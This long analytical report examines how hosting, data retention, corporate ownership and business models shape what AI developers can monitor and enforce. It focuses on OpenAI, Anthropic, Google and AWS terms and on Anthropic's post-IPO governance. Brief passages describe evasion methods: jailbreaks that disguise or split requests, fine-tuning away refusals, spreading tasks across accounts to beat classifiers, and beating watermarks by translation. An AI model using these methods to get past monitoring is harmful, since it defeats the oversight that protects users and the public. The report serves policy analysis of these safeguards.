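# How ownership, business model and visibility of use limit AI safeguards

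## What a safeguard requires of the developer

AI developers are the companies and research groups that train AI models and supply them to other people. Most also try to limit the harm that can result. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model's misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as training a chatbot to refuse to help with a weapon or closing a fraudster's account. What a developer can do depends partly on engineering skill, but also on how the model reaches its users, what the developer can observe after that, who owns and funds the company, and how much inconvenience paying customers will accept.

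### Weights, inference, APIs and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in files, so anyone with the files and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Running a model to compute a response to a prompt is called inference. Training is a large cost that the developer pays before the model earns anything. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Every prompt adds to the cost of inference, so that cost grows with the number of customers.

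An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model that someone else runs. For example, a law firm's document tool can send a contract to a developer's servers and display the summary it gets back, without the firm ever holding the model's weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, usually to suit it to a task such as legal drafting or medical note-taking. Some developers offer fine-tuning through the API, where they can inspect the data a customer supplies. A customer who holds the weights can fine-tune the model in private, and can remove safeguards as easily as add legal vocabulary.

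### Four powers

Nearly every safeguard draws on one or more of four powers.

Seeing use means being able to observe what people ask a model and what it returns. A developer may see only the number of requests, scan each request as it arrives, or keep records and search them months later. Knowing the user means being able to connect a request to a person or an organisation. A verified identity helps with this much more than a credit card on file, but a business customer may have thousands of users of its own whom the developer has never dealt with. Intervening during use means changing the outcome while the model is working, for example by blocking a response, slowing an account down or ending a session. Repairing or withdrawing the model means replacing the version everyone uses with a corrected one, or taking it out of service.

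In practice, these powers lie with whoever runs the inference, which is not always the company that trained the model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the product of an April 2024 workshop, notes that a platform hosting other people's models can monitor usage much as an application developer can. A developer that lets someone else run its model loses most of its ability to see how the model is used, unless a contract restores some of it.

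### From structured access to tiers

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the best early explanation of why hosting matters. The debate at the time was about which code and models researchers should publish and which they should withhold. Shevlane objected that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer that controls only the information must give users either too little to use the tool or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were sometimes offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

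Shevlane proposed structured access as an alternative, in which the developer keeps the model's files and lets others use the system under two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering or copying the system. Use controls do not last without this second set, because a user with the weights can retrain the model until the restriction is gone. Hosting also lets the developer change its decisions about access later, which it cannot do once others have copied the files.

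Critics can fairly object that this concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane answers that publishing a model lets each person use it freely but gives no one a say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. That answer depends on such bodies existing, and the developer sets the rules until they do.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range from closed to open release into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. Different controls work at different levels. Through an API, the developer can track accounts and cap their usage. Once a model is downloadable, users can weaken or disable its content filters, and a licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce because nobody can fully observe how the model is used. Approving users one by one works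 tolerably for a hosted model but poorly for a downloadable one. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

By 2025 some of the same researchers thought that release was the wrong thing to measure. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguished whether a model is available from whether people can use it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Anyone can use a closed model through a simple chat window without such hardware, including malicious users with few technical skills. So an "open" model can reach fewer people than a closed one, which affects how hard its misuse is to manage. *Opening the Scope of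 Openness in AI* (2025) cautions that "access" covers both calling an API and downloading components, although the two do not give the same guarantees.

The most recent proposals sort access into tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie the release of weights to concrete, testable safety criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grade access by a system's capability, autonomy, safety and field of use, with full frontier systems in the top tier. Any scheme that gives some users more access than others depends on the four powers, because it requires a developer or host that can tell users apart and hold them to their tier.

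### What each safeguard needs

| Safeguard | Seeing use | Knowing the user | Intervening during use | Repairing or withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No | No | No | Yes, to keep it effective |
| Classifiers on requests and responses | Yes, as they pass | No | Yes | No |
| Account bans | Yes, to find grounds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rate limits | A count is enough | An account is enough | Yes | No |
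| Incident investigation | Yes, with records | Yes | No | No |
| Recall | No | Only to warn customers | No | Yes |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of good refusals. The training changes the model's weights, so it keeps working even where the developer can't see how the model is used. However, further fine-tuning can undo it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from an association of leading developers, reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. Users can also get around refusal training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request or break it into steps. Developers respond by patching the model, which requires being able to replace the version in use, and heavy patching tends to make the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

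Classifiers are separate automated checks that score a request or a response and can block it. They work without knowing who the user is, which helps privacy but also leaves a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can evade one common type by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. To catch this, the developer needs records and some idea of who is behind each account.

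The effectiveness of an account ban depends on how well the developer knows its users. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections*, a manual for responding to incidents after a model's launch, that it is easy to identify paying customers but harder to identify the people who use a customer's application. To ban those people, the developer needs identity checks and an agreement with the customer to share data. Where new accounts are free, a ban does little to stop a determined offender.

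Rate limits cap how much anyone can get from a model in a given time. A common design gives each account a stock of tokens that requests use up and that refills on a schedule. The developer doesn't need to read what users write. In an invented scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit, users build autonomous agents on the model, and journalists discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It can do this because it controls access and has a customer list. But it learns of the misuse from journalists, and a developer that can see little of its own traffic will often have to rely on that kind of luck.

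A developer needs stored records to investigate an incident. Logs let it find patterns that its real-time checks missed, but they also hold material that customers may not want anyone to keep. If a contract requires zero data retention, which forbids keeping prompts and responses after processing, the developer may have little left to investigate.

Recall is the least targeted measure on the list. A developer can quickly recall a model it hosts. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for other companies to build much on it, and they worry that developers will hesitate to recall a model that many companies have built on. After an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the developer cannot recall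 the downloaded copies.

### Possible and affordable

A safeguard is technically feasible if the method works and the developer has the powers needed to apply it. It is commercially feasible if the developer can also afford it and keep its customers.

Safeguards can be expensive to run and can drive customers away. Screening traffic with a language model adds expense and delay to every input, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a smaller, cheaper screening model may be less accurate. Solaiman and colleagues note that refusals and false alarms put people off. Competition also pushes developers towards faster launches, wider access and less friction. A shutdown can break products that customers have built on a model and send those customers to a rival. Service contracts may make a shutdown harder still by guaranteeing a minimum uptime, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write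 in exceptions for emergencies in advance.

OpenAI's text watermark suggests that commercial interests can delay a safeguard that already exists. The method gives ChatGPT's writing a faint statistical pattern that readers do not notice but a detector can find. OpenAI could apply it because OpenAI runs the inference; someone running a downloaded model could leave it out. Internal documents rated the tool 99.9% effective, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. By August 2024 it had been ready for about a year, but OpenAI had not released it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, gives a likely reason: in an internal survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a detector would put them off. A separate worldwide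 survey of the general public, also commissioned by OpenAI, found four-to-one support for detecting AI text.

Technical doubts may explain part of the delay. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes OpenAI's statement that the watermark held up well against paraphrasing but less well against translation or wholesale rewording, so a careful cheat could have beaten it. But many people are not careful, and a detector that caught only them would have been of some use to teachers. Technical doubts also do not explain why the company was asking users whether they would mind the watermark.

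To estimate the size of such trade-offs, this report uses an invented developer from here on. The developer earns $10 billion a year from its API, spends $4 billion a year on inference, and handles 100 million requests a day, or 36.5 billion a year. An average request therefore brings in about 27 cents and costs about 11 cents to run. The remaining $6 billion has to cover training, staff and everything else.

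A safeguard that adds 1% to this developer's inference bill costs $40 million a year. If a safeguard drives away 1% of customers, the developer loses $100 million in revenue and saves $40 million on inference, a net loss of $60 million, assuming those customers are typical. Spending 3% more on inference would therefore cost the company as much as losing 2% of its customers. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in a thousand would turn away about 100,000 legitimate requests a day.

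## Finding out who can approve, pay for or overrule a safeguard

The chief executive or a manager further down normally decides whether a developer will accept a loss of $60 million a year to keep a safeguard. Shareholders almost never vote on how long to keep prompts or how strict to make a filter. But they choose the directors, who can replace the chief executive, and investors can hold back money, so an expensive safeguard lasts only as long as these people tolerate it.

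### Reading a company's ownership

Ownership is a poor guide to control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the company's final prospectus, reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 10%, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), yet they can outvote all the other shareholders on most questions. Readers can find out who controls a company by checking who elects each director and who can remove one before the term ends. For a listed company, this information is in its charter and in the prospectus it files before selling shares to the public.

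Private agreements can limit the powers a charter appears to give. Before Anthropic listed, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees, chose four of the company's seven directors, or 57%. But some board decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the consent of a particular director appointed by investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, could not establish which decisions, because the agreement that lists them is not public. If it covered every major decision, the trust's directors could block major decisions but could not pass them on their own.

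The charter also sets the directors' aims. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty protects directors who choose an expensive safeguard but doesn't require them to choose one. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. Fried and Reiter explain that under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A member of the public can sue the company over harm that a model causes, but can't sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

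### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
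| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders decide who gets them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot decide alone, because each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four founders are enough. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split the same way as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Issuing more shares does not dilute the Class F share. It lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and another 450 days then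 pass, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports, and the employees' Class E shares lapse with it. Other events, such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can also end it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

The trust fills the other four seats. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Four trustees were serving when the company filed: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

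The trust's majority of four seats out of seven may also be weaker than it looks. According to Fried and Reiter, one of the trust's four directors in April 2026 was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. If she sided with management, the other three could not carry a vote. She also sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there but exempts companies that have a controlling holder, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption. The members of the board's separate safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That committee is the one for outsiders to ask whether a particular safeguard reached the board.

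The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Previously, a super-majority of shareholders could rewrite the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a kill switch and argue that it made the trustees less likely to act rashly but more likely to do too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the October filing in detail in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

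So final authority has moved from investors to people who work at the company. They may care more about its mission than a pension fund would, but the trustees would be trying to stop plans made by these same people. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer committed to safety and tried to use their board majority against them.

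### Five other developers

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the public benefit corporation and appoints every director. Fried and Reiter explain that on safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not profit. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto decisions, and investors have no power to end the arrangement.

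However, nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the people with the veto are largely checking themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce the foundation's duties, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political clout to do so. OpenAI could list its shares in 2027, and Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if investors dislike it.

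Mark Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta. He has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull, and no trust or foundation oversees him. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. SpaceX, which owns the AI business that began as xAI, went public in June 2026 with power similarly concentrated in Elon Musk's hands. xAI was a public benefit corporation for about a year but had gone back to being an ordinary company by 2024, according to Gadinis (2026).

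Alphabet, Google's parent, is also an ordinary listed company, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes. Its business sets it apart more than its share structure does. Alphabet trains its Gemini models, runs them in its own data centres and builds them into its own search engine, phones and office software. It can apply a safeguard in those products without another cloud company's cooperation and can pay for it with advertising revenue. But its managers also have to consider how a strict filter would affect several other products.

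Outsiders know least about private companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also founded. This backing lets DeepSeek give models away without first finding customers. DeepSeek also doesn't have to publish a prospectus, so it is hard to tell who inside the company could overrule Liang. The Chinese government could overrule him regardless of who owns the shares.

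### What each business model rewards

A developer that sells an API to businesses earns money from every request. Its customers want reliable output and a model that outsiders can't easily trick into leaking data, so safeguards that provide these help sales. Customers are less happy about record-keeping, questions about their own users, or the sudden withdrawal of a model they have built on. Rate limits directly reduce revenue. If the invented developer turns away 1% of requests, it loses as much money as it would by losing 1% of its customers.

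When a developer charges a flat monthly price, rate limits can save it money instead of losing it revenue, because the heaviest users can cost more to serve than they pay. The developer also runs the app, so it needs no other company's permission to check conversations. Its main risk is annoying users, and that is probably one reason OpenAI has not released its watermark.

Advertising revenue depends on users' attention. A developer that sells advertising has a good reason to filter abuse, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it, but much less reason to end a long conversation with a lonely or distressed user. Lawsuits create an opposing incentive. Gioino notes that OpenAI faces several wrongful death cases alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Meta's settlement suggests that legal claims can cost a company a great deal, but also that many years can pass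 before it has to pay.

When a cloud company resells a model, it brings in customers and handles much of the relationship with them. This favours safeguards built into the model, such as refusal training, over identity checks that the cloud company would have to carry out. Customers can often choose a competing model from the same cloud company, so they can easily leave a developer with stricter rules.

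Some developers give away their models' weights because wide use helps another business, such as cloud computing or advertising. They have reason to pay for refusal training, which keeps embarrassing outputs out of the news, but approving users one at a time would limit the wide use they want. Downloads also bring in no revenue to pay for a team to investigate misuse, even where the developer could find out about it.

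### Large customers and suppliers

A few customers can matter more than the general policy. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. Many customers can cut their spending at any time. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts revenue for those months at $33.2 billion, so the five spent about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. A customer that size can ask for an exemption from a safeguard and expect the company to seriously consider it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's filing already discusses problems over data retention with its Fable model.

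Suppliers have a different kind of influence, which comes from their contracts. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic has committed to pay $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary, much of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic. Google is a shareholder too, but its shares carry no general vote. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that the contracts don't show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

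The commitments make it expensive to delay a model for safety reasons, even if no supplier objects, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic can cover the difference for now, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised about another $117 billion in November.

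### The price of a retention rule

Suppose that 30% of the invented developer's revenue, or $3 billion a year, comes from customers who demand zero data retention. The developer decides to keep everyone's prompts and responses for a while to investigate misuse. If a third of those customers leave, it loses $1 billion a year in revenue. Not serving them saves $400 million on inference if they are typical customers, so the net cost is $600 million a year.

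| Share of these customers who leave | Revenue lost per year | Inference saved | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $300 million | $120 million | $180 million |
| One in three | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
| One in two | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $900 million |

The developer can't know in advance which row it will end up in. Customers who threaten to leave during a negotiation may stay, especially if moving to another model would take months of work. Their decision also depends largely on what competitors offer. If every comparable developer kept records, unhappy customers would have few alternatives.

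On purely financial grounds, a rule that costs $600 million a year has to prevent at least that much in expected losses, for example by lowering the yearly chance of a $60 billion disaster by one percentage point. But the developer would probably not bear the whole $60 billion. Anthropic warned investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If the developer bore only a quarter of the loss, the rule would have to lower the chance by four percentage points to pay for itself. Other people would bear the remaining three-quarters, which would not appear in the company's accounts. A trust or foundation is supposed to give a say in the decision to someone who takes those losses into account.

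### Whether structure determines conduct

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who owned valuable equity. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and nearly all of its 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

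Fried and Reiter compare this with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, independent directors kept the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, and Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases, people whose job was to protect a mission harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Their argument is useful because most critics worry that such guardians will do too little. But it rests on two cases, and nobody knows how safely OpenAI would have behaved if its board had left Altman alone.

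Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 supports the critics who expect too little from unusual governance. The company had previously paused development of models it could classify as dangerous, but it now said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Its trust and its duty to the public were already in place when it made this change. Fried and Reiter blame competition. By their reasoning, if any single company with unusual governance gives up a profitable opportunity for safety, a company without such governance can take it.

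Anthropic's later statements fit that explanation. Moran reports that in September Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz finds that the October filing commits Anthropic to doing very little of this on its own. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it wants the other measures to apply to everyone. Competition is a good reason for that position, but a company that simply wanted to stay ahead would give the same reason. The two motives would lead to different actions only if rivals agreed to slow down and Anthropic had to choose whether to join them.

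The filing also gives critics a reason to doubt how much Anthropic wants to slow down. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei described the company's aims differently at the listing. Moran reports him saying that the goal was to make the industry better whether or not Anthropic was winning.

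Competition can't explain everything, though. In February 2026, the month it changed its pause policy, Anthropic refused demands from the US Department of Defense over military use of its models, at serious commercial risk. OpenAI did not visibly resist. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, points out that OpenAI had the more elaborate structure and concludes that the leaders' conviction made the difference. Anthropic therefore gave up one costly commitment and kept another under the same competitive pressure. One possible reason is that a pause stops a developer from building its next model, while losing a customer, even a very large one, does not.

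Goldblatt's conclusion may understate the effect of structure over a longer period. Anthropic's Class F share now makes it much harder to outvote or replace a leader with strong convictions. But Zuckerberg and Musk have the same kind of protection without a trust alongside it. Concentrated voting power protects whatever the people in charge already want to do, including dropping a safeguard.

There are too few companies to settle the question. Fried and Reiter could find only three, including an ice cream maker, that have ever let mission guardians override investors in this way. The leading AI developers also differ in their founders, customers, countries and sources of money, so ranking Anthropic above Meta on a scorecard would not show that the trust was the reason. Someone judging a developer should find out who could approve a $600 million safeguard, but it is better evidence if those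 people have already paid for one.

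## Listing what the developer can see and change in each sales channel

A developer willing to pay for a safeguard may still be unable to apply it in some sales channels, the routes by which a model reaches its users. For example, it may see every conversation in its own app but none on a customer's servers, so whether it monitors misuse usually depends on the channel.

### Making the inventory

The inventory is a table with a row for each channel, and extra rows where customers in the same channel have different terms. Each row lists who stores prompts and responses, for how long, who may read them, who can block a request and who can close an account. Most of this information is in the documents companies publish for their customers' engineers and lawyers.

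Storage periods are the easiest part to find. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. SpaceXSI, the developer that began as xAI, stores API requests and responses for 30 days, according to SpaceXSI's *Security*. As of February 2026, Google kept requests and responses for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

A company may store prompts without anyone reading them. At Google, authorised employees may read content that automated systems have flagged. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through Amazon Bedrock. AWS normally bars its own operators from accessing Bedrock customers' data, but its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for particular models.

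Whoever runs the inference can block a request, and whoever has the contract with the customer can usually close the account. Google may first send an email, then limit or suspend access, and close the account as a last resort. In July 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, described a similar process in which it emailed customers and usually gave them a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases.

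Few models come through every channel, so the examples below are from several companies.

| Channel | Who stores prompts and responses | Who may read them | Who can block a request | Who can close an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app: Claude | Anthropic, under its consumer policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Direct API: OpenAI, default terms | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
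| Direct API: Google, default terms | Google, 55 days | Authorised Google staff, if flagged | Google | Google |
| Direct API: SpaceXSI, default terms | SpaceXSI, 30 days | SpaceXSI, to audit suspected abuse | SpaceXSI | SpaceXSI |
| API with zero data retention: OpenAI | Nobody, except for suspected child abuse images | OpenAI reviewers, those images only | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Cloud reseller: OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | AWS | AWS |
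| Cloud reseller: Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS, all traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | AWS, partly with Anthropic's classifiers | AWS |
| Cloud reseller: OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft, for abuse review | Authorised Microsoft staff, if automated review is not enough | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Customer-run system | The customer, for as long as it likes | The customer | The customer | The customer; the developer can only end the contract |
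| Download | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Nobody |

In the last two rows, the developer sees only what the customer chooses to send. Some customer-run systems have no outside network connection, so a customer who wants to share records has to carry them out by hand.

### Zero data retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring

OpenAI stores API data in abuse monitoring logs to help it catch misuse. It also stores what it calls application state, which is data a feature needs to work, such as earlier messages in a conversation the customer wants to continue.

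Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of the logs, but the customer can still use features that store data. If the customer's chatbot uses a common OpenAI interface with the default settings, OpenAI keeps the responses for at least 30 days as application state. With zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI also turns off that kind of storage, even if a request is set to use it. Customers need OpenAI's approval for either arrangement, and they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

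If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also suspend ZDR for a particular customer's use of certain models by giving written notice. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Under a different arrangement, it may keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. OpenAI can suspend ZDR for a suspicious customer only if the data it still has gives it reason for suspicion.

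Google's version removes more from the log. According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, once the company approves a project for ZDR, it clears prompts, responses and identifying details such as IP addresses and account IDs before it writes the log. An investigator could not later tell from the log who sent a request or what it contained.

Many SpaceXSI customers don't need approval to use ZDR. A team's administrator can often switch it on from a settings page, although the company advises most customers not to, because they would lose features such as file storage and discounted batch processing. By not requiring approval, SpaceXSI gives up a chance to ask these customers who they are and why they want no records.

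### What remains under ZDR

Some metadata usually remains. A developer has to count requests in order to bill for them, and SpaceXSI still logs administrative events, such as the creation of a new access key. The developer can see from these records that an account suddenly became ten times busier, but not whether someone was using it to write malware or to translate a large archive.

The developer can also keep automated flags. As of June 2026, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers for customers with ZDR. These results might show that an account triggered a warning about cyberattacks 40 times in a day, which would be enough to justify calling the customer even if the prompts are gone.

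According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, under any customer arrangement, including zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR therefore hinders investigations much less than its name suggests. But the exception helps only with misuse that a classifier recognises at the time, so investigators who later discover a new kind of attack can't go back through ZDR requests that weren't flagged.

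Several companies' terms make an exception for child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report apparent material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, but not to search for it. OpenAI scans images and files when customers upload them, and if its classifier finds a possible match, it keeps the image for manual review even under zero data retention. On Bedrock, AWS may block the request, store and review the flagged image, and file a report. The exception covers only the suspected image, so it doesn't justify keeping the rest of the customer's traffic.

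### What a developer loses through a cloud reseller

An inventory with one row for each cloud company will get some of them wrong, because the same company can offer Claude in two ways. On Bedrock, AWS handles the customer's data. Claude Platform on AWS is charged to the same AWS bill, but Anthropic runs the service and handles the data under the same retention policy as its own API. Google Cloud also offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. In Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic handles the data.

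The rules on Bedrock also vary by model. AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, according to the November 2026 version of its *Data retention*. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and checks it automatically. For Claude Fable, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. Fable is a Covered Model, Anthropic's label for a model capable enough to need extra retention and access rules. Anthropic requires the 30 days so that someone can look for misuse spread over many requests.

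On Bedrock, that someone is now AWS. Anthropic does not receive the stored prompts or responses, but it may get summaries. In early June 2026, an older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share classifier statistics with the companies whose models it sells. The later version for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud omits that sentence, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still gets those statistics.

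Anthropic can still change the model on Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* explains that Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. On 12 June, after a US government export control order, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 from all users, and AWS did so. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recounts that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the model returned to Bedrock on 1 July. So a developer that can't read prompts in a channel may still be able to repair or withdraw its model there, as long as the reseller cooperates.

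### Whether Fable 5 data left AWS

Early reports about Fable 5 described a different arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them.

That accurately described the terms at the time. When AWS launched the model on 9 June, it told customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" once they opted in. The model worked only with the "provider_data_share" setting. A week later, AWS's *Data retention* still described prompts and responses as shared with Anthropic.

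But the companies contradicted this from the start. In another launch announcement, AWS (2026) described Bedrock as keeping data within AWS's infrastructure. Chris Farris of the security firm Securosis pointed out that month that the retained data was also in AWS according to Anthropic's support pages. He suggested that both accounts could be true if the data sat on AWS's computers while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Anthropic would then still have had the access that many customers objected to.

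On 26 July, AWS still required customers to agree to sharing. By 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out, AWS had introduced a setting called "aws_review", under which Amazon staff do the human review and Anthropic receives nothing. In November, AWS said the old setting was a leftover that no longer causes any sharing, and extended the new arrangement to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

AWS's statements in the autumn concern its current practice, so they don't establish whether Anthropic read any Bedrock customer's prompts during the summer. Anthropic may have had access to the prompts of any customer that used Fable 5 on Bedrock between 9 and 12 June, or from 1 July until the terms changed.

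Complaints probably contributed to the change. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the sharing rule a deal-breaker, and another user whose company had a health data agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. The new arrangement addresses both objections. It also makes Anthropic rely on AWS's reviewers to notice misuse of its most capable generally available models on Bedrock.

### One model under several sets of terms

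Suppose a bank's software team uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API, its fraud team uses it through Bedrock, a subsidiary uses it through Claude Platform on AWS, and some employees use the consumer app on their own phones. Anthropic holds the records of all this use except the fraud team's, which AWS holds. If someone in the bank spread a harmful project across all four channels, neither company would have a complete record of it.

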